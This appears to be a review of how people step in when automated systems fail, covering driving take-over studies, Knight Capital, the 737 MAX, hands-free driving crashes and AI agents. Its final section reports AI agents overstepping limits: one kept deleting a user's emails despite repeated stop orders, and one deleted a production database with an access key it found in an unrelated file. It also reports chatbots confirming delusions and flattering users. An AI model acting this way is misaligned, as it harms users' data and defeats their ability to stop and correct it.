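In driving experiments, drivers took over one second faster the second time than the first. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition, so many published averages include people who had just practised. A driver whose car first fails after two years of trouble-free commuting is more like a participant on the first trial, and may well be slower.

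### Assistants with a voice or a body

Few researchers have used driving simulators to test whether the human-like cues that raise trust in a self-driving car also make people slower to take over.

*Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance* describes a study in which 24 people aged 19 to 33 each made four simulated drives with different assistants. The assistant was either a voice alone or a small humanoid robot, and it spoke either plainly ("Exit ahead") or conversationally ("We are entering a new road"). Each request to take control came 4.5 seconds before a hazard.

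Average take-over times were between 1.40 and 1.46 seconds for all four assistants, with no significant difference. However, the researchers used the same words for the take-over request in both styles, so the experiment tested the effect of earlier small talk, not the wording of the request.

The conversational style had mixed effects on the other measures. When the researchers paused the simulation and asked about the traffic, people knew less about it with the conversational assistant than with the plain one. But they drove more steadily after taking over with the conversational assistant, for example keeping a straighter course past roadworks. The researchers suggest that people relied on the conversational assistant to keep them informed, and that the plain one annoyed them, so they drove less carefully. They tested neither explanation, and with 24 people and so many measures, some of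 the differences may be due to chance.

The results also don't fit a simple chain in which human-like cues raise trust and trust makes people less attentive. The conversational style reduced awareness without raising trust. The robot raised trust slightly, and people glanced away from the road more often when it was there, but they knew more about the traffic.

*Anthropomorphic Design and Self-Reported Behavioral Trust* (Lawson-Guidigbe, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, 2023) compared a car with no assistant, one with a voice assistant and one whose voice assistant also had a visible three-dimensional form. People played a game on a phone until the car asked them to take over, with either 60 or 10 seconds' notice. Their trust ratings after these requests did not differ significantly between the three designs. People who saw the car as more human-like trusted it more, but as in the investment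 chatbot experiment, this correlation doesn't show that the design caused the trust.

Trust can also make people take over faster. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, had 30 people drive with humanoid robots that described the road and issued take-over requests. For half of the participants, everything the robot told them was correct. For the other half, one in three pieces of information about certain events was wrong. People with the accurate robots took over sooner. (Ignoring a request had no serious consequence, because the simulated car would then avoid the obstacle by itself.)

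Trust may speed up some interventions and delay others. A driver who trusts an assistant may obey its alarm at once, but may also look at the road less and so be slower to notice a fault that sets off no alarm. An experiment in which the alarm always works can detect only the first effect.

Human-like cues may also help direct attention. According to the University of Glasgow's *Attention-grabbing virtual agents could help improve safety of self-driving cars*, an animated robot displayed in augmented-reality glasses may work as well as a conventional visual warning when it turns and points towards a hazard. The researchers also found that giving the robot too much personality may distract drivers.

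To test over-trust directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people a human-like or a plain assistant, let the car drive well for a long time, and then introduce a fault without an alarm. They could then see whether people with the human-like assistant took longer to notice. The experiments with voices and robots instead measured how people respond to a request or warning.

### How well the results apply outside the simulator

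Participants in these experiments know that they will have to take over, and they can sometimes tell roughly when from the procedure. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), the experimenter told people to start a side task about a minute before each take-over request, and a countdown then showed how many seconds they had left. Such hints probably make people take over faster than they would on an ordinary journey.

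Drivers could be slower to take back control in a simulator because they are in no real danger. Zhang and colleagues point out that they may feel little need to hurry, and think the direction of an effect is more likely to hold on the road than its exact size. Liang and colleagues calculated an average take-over time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs that four manufacturers reported for real cars. Those drivers were probably testing the cars and watching for trouble, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter reading email would react.

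Simulator sessions are also too short for people to form the habits that develop over months of fault-free use, so these experiments may underestimate over-trust even when they measure the take-over accurately.

The largest gap concerns drivers who get no alarm. Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that these drivers respond only about 0.6 seconds later, but timing in those experiments started at an event on the road that drivers could respond to. A person looking at a phone may not see such an event for several seconds, and at 120 km/h a car travels 167 metres in five seconds.

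Alarms in real cars can also come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars in situations that their steering systems could not handle. One car warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. People in the reaction-time experiments needed about that long to choose between two buttons when they were already watching the screen.

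A system can't warn about something it hasn't detected. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 cases in which a car was rapidly closing on the one in front. In about 30% of them, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded data, appeared there late or didn't match it. The researchers could not tell whether the car's sensors had missed the vehicle or only the recording had. If the sensors had, only the driver could have noticed it in time.

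## Accident investigations in finance, aviation and driving

Unlike volunteers in a simulator, the people whom accident investigators study did not expect to have to take over and had a great deal to lose. Investigators can often use computer logs and flight recorders to work out when a fault began, when somebody could have noticed it and what people then did.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, traded about 397 million shares by mistake in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the cause to software that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

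According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an automated router at Knight split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted filled shares, and Power Peg would no longer have stopped when the customer's order was filled, but Knight did not test for this.

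In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked. On the eighth server, the setting still switched on Power Peg. The next trading day on which customers used the new service went as follows:

- At 8:01 a.m. one of Knight's systems began to email a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. They concerned a separate batch of orders for early trading. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
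- At 9:30 the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a large volume of trades piling up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order.
- For about 45 minutes, technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and new orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too.
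- At about 10:15 Knight stopped the orders. The router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Faster reflexes would have made almost no difference. The router made about 1,500 trades a second on average, but pressing a stop button one second sooner would have prevented only 0.04% of the total. Senior staff saw the trades pile up when the market opened, but they could not quickly find out where the trades were coming from. The account held trades from several sources, and nobody used the emails that named the fault. The monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

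Knight based its attempted repair on a wrong diagnosis. The original fault was on the one server that lacked the new code, but Knight naturally suspected that code because it had just installed it.

Knight could have disconnected the router before looking for the cause. But the router handled about 1% of trading in US-listed shares, and a technician might well hesitate to switch off something that important on a suspicion. Knight had no procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

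An automatic limit would have acted much faster than any person. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account exceeded its limit in less than a second.

Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The company agreed to pay $12 million to settle the 2012 case, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

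The SEC did not report how many harmless messages of the same kind staff received on other mornings. Without that number, we cannot fully judge whether it was careless to ignore the 97 emails, even though they look like an obvious warning in hindsight.

### The flash crash and a five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by about 900 points in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next 15. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, investigated together. They published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

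The two regulators traced the crash to a mutual fund that began using an algorithm at 2:32 p.m. to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not start the crash, but they added to the fall by rapidly passing the contracts among themselves. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

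The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with the recovery because it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in saying so, and prices had fallen so far that buyers might have returned without the pause. But CME's explanation is plausible, because the market had been falling for minutes and turned almost as soon as the pause ended.

If the pause did work, it worked before anyone had diagnosed the collapse. Five seconds is long enough for a person to respond to a signal but hardly long enough to find out why a market is falling. The investigators needed almost five months, and others still disputed their answer. The market-data company Nanex concluded that the fund's algorithm had not pushed prices down and that most of its sales came after the market had reached its lowest point. The exchange's computers only had to detect that the price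 was moving dangerously, a much easier task than the one Knight's technicians attempted.

The pause covered only the futures. Some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices, as low as a penny, until about 3 p.m. These trades were possible because dealers had left offers in the market at prices they never expected anyone to accept.

### Price swings too fast for people

Many smaller crashes are over before anyone could respond. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) found 18,520 sudden swings in American share prices from 2006 to 2011. In each swing, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in less than 1.5 seconds. Two of their examples, one crash and one rise, each lasted 25 thousandths of a second.

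They then asked whether the very short swings differed in kind from the longer ones. The sizes of swings that lasted more than a second fitted a power law, a common pattern in market prices in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. When the researchers included shorter swings, the power law no longer fitted well. The change came at about 0.65 seconds for crashes and 0.95 seconds for rises. Johnson and colleagues point out that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realize that their king is in checkmate. They infer that below this limit humans no longer take part and the market enters an "all-machine phase".

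To explain the change, Johnson and colleagues used a simple model in which *N* traders watch the last *m* price movements and choose among 2^(*m*+1) strategies. When there are more strategies than traders, few traders make the same move at once, but when there are fewer, crowds form and buy or sell together. With 1,000 traders and *m* = 10, there are 2,048 strategies, or about two per trader. With *m* = 3, there are only 16, so about 62 traders share each one. Doubling the number of traders doubles the typical price swing in the crowded case but raises it by only about 40% in the uncrowded case. The researchers argue that very fast algorithms must be simple, with little room for memory, which makes *m* small and crowding likely.

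Johnson, Zhao and colleagues published a revised version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, in a scientific journal in 2013. Its abstract describes a new kind of market behaviour that appears "as humans lose the ability to intervene in real time".

#### Criticism of the machine ecology

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) proposed a more ordinary cause. It examined 5,140 of these events from four especially volatile months and classified about 68% as the result of intermarket sweep orders. This type of order lets a trader buy or sell at once on a single exchange, even if other exchanges have better prices. The trader must also send orders to the other exchanges, but American rules protect only the best price on each one. After the orders at those protected prices are filled, the rest of a large order can trade at worse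 and worse prices on the first exchange while better ones remain elsewhere.

On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs's share price fell by 1.6% in less than 0.4 seconds and immediately recovered. The crash consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 came from sweep orders.

Johnson and colleagues argued that a badly designed market rule was unlikely to be the cause, because rises were about as common as crashes. That argument works only against a rule that affects falling prices but not rising ones. Traders can use sweep orders to buy or sell, so these orders could produce both rises and crashes. Golub and colleagues identified the type of order but not why traders sent it, and they could not classify 28% of the events.

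Newer data suggest that a shortage of buyers and sellers causes such swings. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) examined 100 heavily traded American shares in each of two years and found 526 swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 swings happened on a single day, 28 January, nearly all of them in the shares of American Airlines. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before a swing, and large price jumps often involved little trading. When few offers are left in the market, one order can move the price a long way. An earlier study of 2007 and 2008 found that 60% of the swings were each set off by a single large order. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it hardly matters whether a person or a machine sends the order.

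These criticisms weaken the theory that crowds of algorithms cause the crashes, but the crashes are still too fast for a person to stop. The events that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 0.41 seconds on average, while people in the reaction-time experiments needed 0.55 seconds to choose between two buttons. Any protection therefore has to be in place beforehand, even if a person starts the crash.

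### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had minutes to respond, but Boeing had assumed they would need far less time. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

Both aircraft had software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. On both flights a sensor reading was wrong. Pilots could reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

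The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, took part in both investigations. Its recommendations in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) concern how Boeing and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had judged MCAS to be safe.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, correct it immediately and follow a procedure they knew by heart. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, but it moved the simulated stabilizer directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that could make MCAS move it. The pilots felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop and a wheel turn beside them, but they did not get the other alerts that a false reading would set off.

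In the real flights, those alerts started around take-off. The captain's control column shook, a warning that the aircraft is about to lose lift, and the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and height. MCAS activated only later, when the crew retracted the wing flaps. By then they had several apparent problems to deal with.

#### Three crews with the same kind of fault

The Lion Air crew corrected the first two nose-down movements. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, and retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully correct.

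The pilots had reacted in time more than 20 times without removing the cause. Boeing expected pilots to recognize continuous stabilizer movement as a known fault, a runaway stabilizer. But each correction interrupted the movement, which may have made the fault look less like the one in the manual.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same faulty reading and shaking column. They too corrected several movements before they realized that the stabilizer was moving by itself. The captain then used two switches to cut power to its motor. When he turned the power back on, the problem returned, so he cut the power again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

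The fault was survivable, but even the successful crew responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed. The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights and that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual that told pilots to cut the power to the stabilizer and leave it off. After the stabilizer had moved automatically twice, the crew discussed the cutoff switches and apparently used them. They knew the right step, but the aircraft was already in a position that made the next one difficult. The stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. About 32 seconds before impact, they briefly raised the nose with electric power, which suggests that they had turned it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down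 again.

As in Casner and colleagues' experiment with airline pilots, people who knew a procedure did not always recognize when to use it. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault can set off before they assume that pilots will respond quickly, and that the FAA develop better ways to test such assumptions. It also asked for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts sound at once.

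Boeing and the FAA overestimated how well pilots would respond to MCAS; the pilots did not over-trust the system. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the assumptions behind the aircraft's approval did not match what the crews experienced, and stressed that the NTSB's recommendations were not an analysis of the pilots' actions.

### Hands-free driving

In the driving experiments, an alarm usually signalled that people should take over. In 2024, two Fords hit stationary cars while their drivers were using BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed on certain roads while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over, but neither the drivers nor their cars did anything to avoid the collisions.

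The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes. In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, another Ford, travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. The records from both Fords show no braking or steering by the driver or the system just before impact.

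The San Antonio driver was looking at the car's central screen, and the NTSB concluded that the driver relied too much on the automation and failed to monitor it. In Philadelphia, the NTSB concluded that the driver failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It linked the distraction to over-reliance on BlueCruise. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about over-trust than the San Antonio crash because alcohol, speed and probably a phone were involved.

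In both cases, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. An attentive driver could therefore see the danger in time to act. The Ford drivers may have had less time, because a stationary car can stay hidden until the car in front moves aside. Even drivers in the simulator studies, who usually had an alarm, took 2.7 seconds on average to take over.

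Speed also reduced the time available to react. Someone who first sees an obstacle 100 metres ahead has about 3.1 seconds to react at 72 mph and 5.0 seconds at 45 mph. The NTSB found that at the legal speed, the Ford's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. Both crashes were probably beyond what those systems could handle, because they happened at motorway speed, at night and with a stationary car ahead. The driver was expected to step in when the automation failed, but the emergency braking could not be relied on if the driver also failed to react.

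#### Checking that the driver is watching

Ford tried to prevent over-reliance with a camera that tracks where the driver is looking and an alert for drivers who look away too long, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. Suppose such a system allows four seconds of looking away (an invented figure). A driver who repeatedly looks at a screen for just under four seconds and then at the road for half a second would be looking at the road about 11% of the time and never get an alert. The NTSB recommends judging the pattern of glances over a longer period.

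The camera also could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object in front of it, so a driver could read a phone held in line with the road without getting an alert. Ford was measuring where drivers appeared to be looking, which is easier to detect than attention, much as a company might count clicks as proof that its staff are reviewing an agent's work.

At the NTSB's March 2026 hearing on the crashes, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that hands-free systems are convenient but do not make driving safer, because people who use them often pay less attention (Associated Press, *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety*, 2026). Drivers are much more likely to focus on a phone or screen when automation is on. This doesn't show that automation causes the distraction, since drivers may switch it on because they want to use their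 phones. Two fatal crashes are also too few to establish the systems' overall effect on safety.

Existing crash counts are incomplete. Ford's cars did not automatically send the company direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, so Ford could learn of crashes late. Homendy warned that Tesla's high number of reported crashes does not prove that its system is worse, because Tesla is much better at reporting them (Fortune, 2026). The United States has no clear safety standards for these systems, so the systems differ widely between manufacturers. The NTSB (2026) called for common performance requirements and closer oversight.

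### Seconds, minutes and misplaced trust

The cases differ greatly in how much time people had.

| Case | First sign | Time to act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Emails from 8:01 a.m. | 89 minutes before the market opened, then 45 minutes of mounting losses | Finding the cause, with no rule on when to disconnect |
| Small price crashes | The first falls in price | Less than 1.5 seconds | Human speed |
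| Lion Air flight 610 | Alerts at take-off | About eight minutes after MCAS first acted | Recognizing the fault among several alerts |
| BlueCruise, San Antonio | A stationary car in the lane ahead | Probably a few seconds | A driver who was not watching |

More time would have helped in some of these cases more than in others. A few extra seconds might have saved the people in the cars ahead of the Fords, if the Ford drivers had looked up. Knight's staff had far more time, and one of the steps they took made the damage worse. A designer who knows only that people responded too late cannot tell whether to slow the system down, add an alarm, explain the fault better or let people stop the system before they understand what is wrong.

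The NTSB found that both Ford drivers relied too much on BlueCruise, although it did not chat with them. As on the *Royal Majesty*, over-reliance arose without human-like design. These cases cannot show whether a friendly voice would have made the drivers look away more, or whether it would have made them look away less by describing the traffic.

People who were not operating the systems also misplaced their trust. Before the 2012 losses, Knight's compliance staff reviewed its safeguards and concluded that they met the SEC's rule. The review mostly confirmed that existing safeguards worked as intended, and did not consider what would happen if the router itself went wrong. Boeing and the FAA trusted pilots' reactions. More vigilant technicians or pilots would not have corrected either mistake.

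Investigators differed in how they treated the people operating these systems. The NTSB's probable cause finding for the Philadelphia crash first cites the driver, who was nominally supervising the system, though the agency's recommendations also cover Ford and the government. The SEC penalized Knight rather than its technicians.

### Successful interventions that nobody counts

Accident reports cannot show how often people step in successfully, because a fault that somebody corrects in time rarely leads to an investigation. Suppose two airlines each have ten accidents. Crews at one corrected 990 of 1,000 faults (99%), while crews at the other corrected 10 of 20 (50%). Investigators could not discover this difference from the accidents alone.

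The same gap makes causes hard to judge. The San Antonio driver looked at a screen before the crash, but researchers cannot tell how much this raised the risk without also knowing how often drivers do it on journeys that end safely. Similarly, Knight's staff probably ignored many emails that did not matter.

The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight intervened successfully. After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light to an engineer, but the fault was still there when the next crew took off. The aircraft crashed on that flight, which gave the NTSB reason to describe how the earlier crew had intervened. Estimating how often people can rescue a failing system requires a record of all its faults, including those that caused no harm.

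## AI agents in everyday use: logs, surveys and incident reports

Unlike accident investigators, companies that run AI agents also have records of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Researchers can use these logs to count how often people approve an agent's actions or interrupt it, but they can seldom tell whether those decisions were right. The other main evidence from everyday use is users' own accounts of agents that did serious damage.

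### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, also sells a coding agent called Claude Code. In early 2026, Claude Code required users by default to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

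Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so they were not necessarily becoming complacent. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a request and stopping.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step (being "in the loop"), while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting (being "on the loop").

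Experienced users may be vigilant, but how often they interrupt is weak evidence of it. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad command, so they have little need to interrupt, whereas those who approve everything automatically can stop one only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore become more common even if experienced users caught fewer mistakes overall. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

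People often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and people already had enough help to continue on their own in 7%.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. This group would not include people who gave up on the agent after losing work to it.

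Most turns are short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch closely for that long.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on Claude. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where mistakes may be hardest to spot. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

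### Approving almost everything

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because a careful user who rejects the only three bad prompts in a hundred has the same approval rate as a careless user who rejects three at random.

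Users are much choosier about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code submits for approval. This fits the more favourable reading, in which people save their attention for the decisions that matter most. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which requires no skill at spotting danger.

Many actions no longer produce a permission prompt. About 62% of users have at some point turned off Claude Code's prompts, either entirely or for a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

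To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

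This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. The testers did about a third as well as the user in the earlier worked example, who had a 42% chance of catching the harmful prompt. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest workers. Anthropic does not report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so it's unclear how many of the 143 recognized the danger.

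Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. Six months earlier, it had interpreted experienced users' habits as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations support letting its agent work longer without asking. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that because it sells the agent, but this doesn't make either interpretation wrong. The software developer Simon Willison, who is sceptical of some of Anthropic's other safety claims, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real".

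The two interpretations are compatible, since people may approve individual commands without checking them but examine plans and results. Whether this is sensible depends on how much harm an agent can do before anyone sees the result. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by agents built on Claude are irreversible. That low rate favours watching agents over approving every step, although it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in Anthropic's sample of almost a million.

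### Conversations that users rate highly

People can also hand over their judgement to a chatbot that takes no actions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot over one week in December 2025. They looked for three dangers: that a user would come to believe something false, adopt the chatbot's moral judgements in place of their own, or let it make personal decisions that should reflect their own values.

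Severe cases were rare. The most common kind of severe case, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

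In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent the chatbot's words unchanged and came back for the next message. Later, a few told the chatbot they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe level of this kind of danger received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief, presumably because these users didn't know they had been misled. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or judged something against their own values.

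User satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor warning of over-trust. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this, since people trusted a flattering chatbot more than a critical one. The ratings are weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who choose to leave a rating may also differ from those who don't.

Signs of actual harm in these logs were also more common when users treated the chatbot as an authority or had become emotionally attached to it, a possible link between harm and seeing the chatbot as human-like. But Claude judged both the attachment and the harm from the same conversation, so an error about one could affect the other. Someone in distress may also be prone to both attachment and harm. The researchers caution that their classifications do not give precise rates, and they usually could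 not see what users did after the conversation.

### How many companies treat AI as a colleague?

In the experiment on "AI employees", 23% of the managers surveyed said that their companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts. This is a share of managers, not companies, and large companies employ more managers than small ones. Some companies may list an agent without giving it a name or a personality, while others may give a chatbot a friendly name but leave it off the chart. The practice no longer seems rare, but the figure does not measure how many employees work with an AI that their employer presents as a colleague.

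### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue described on social media how an AI agent had deleted much of her email. Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job was to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that she ran on a Mac mini at home and instructed through a messaging app.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that OpenClaw had handled a small test inbox well for Yue for weeks, "gaining her trust". She then connected it to her real inbox, asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it, "don't action until I tell you to".

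A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, an agent replaces earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation and describes her screenshot of what followed.

At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what was going on. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated the order in capitals. The agent kept running commands, including one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and ended the agent's processes by hand, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*.

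TechBriefly (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails. The loss may not have been permanent, because a note on one of the agent's commands mentions moving emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days.

#### Trust, the stop command, speed and distance

Yue gave the agent her real inbox because it had earned her trust, but that doesn't explain why she couldn't stop it. The weeks of success were evidence that the agent could handle a small inbox, but not much evidence that it could handle a large one, because only a large inbox triggered compaction. Another month of testing on the small inbox would probably not have revealed the fault. In Lee and See's terms, Yue's trust was not specific enough, since she extended it from one task to another that looked similar.

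Yue sent her stop command as a chat message. People usually stop when told to, and a chat window encourages users to expect the same of an agent. But unless the software treats "stop" as an off switch, the agent processes the message like any other text, perhaps after it has finished what it is doing. Ending the process on the computer works whether or not the agent has read anything. Human-like design might therefore do harm even when it doesn't increase trust, because it makes a request look like a control. Yue's first message asked the agent to explain itself, as one might ask a colleague, and a minute passed before she told it not to continue.

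Speed mattered less here than in the other cases. If the agent deleted 200 emails at a steady rate between 6:00 and 6:04, it deleted fewer than one a second, and a working stop command at 6:01 would have saved about 150. Yue noticed the problem, understood it well enough to act, and gave a clear order within about a minute. Most of the remaining delay came after that decision.

Distance caused part of that delay. Somebody who supervises an agent from a phone without a working stop control should allow for the time needed to reach the equipment, as nuclear plants do.

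### PocketOS

PocketOS sells booking software to car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, is the main account of the incident. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test version of the system. When some login details did not match, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held PocketOS's real customer data. To do this, it used an access key it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions.

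Crane alerted the cloud provider, Railway, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

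Railway recovered the database after Crane wrote his post, and the customer has all its data back, according to Abdelwahab in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster. The lasting harm was therefore the outage and the emergency work, not the loss of three months of bookings. The OECD's AI-generated entry on the case still lists "significant data loss", so a researcher who relied on it would overstate the damage.

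Crane and Railway disagree about who was at fault. Crane complained that every Railway key gives full access. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offers more limited keys, but its website did not make clear which one to choose. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had a product to defend.

They agree that the deletion took effect immediately. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but the agent used a programming interface that had no such delay. With the delay, Crane, who responded within ten minutes, could have cancelled the deletion in time. Railway has since added the delay to that interface.

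### The 48,000 files

The deletion of 48,218 working files has the weakest source of the three cases, a Reddit post by the developer that has since been deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the loss on 25 September 2026 with "allegedly" in its headline, and other outlets then reported it too.

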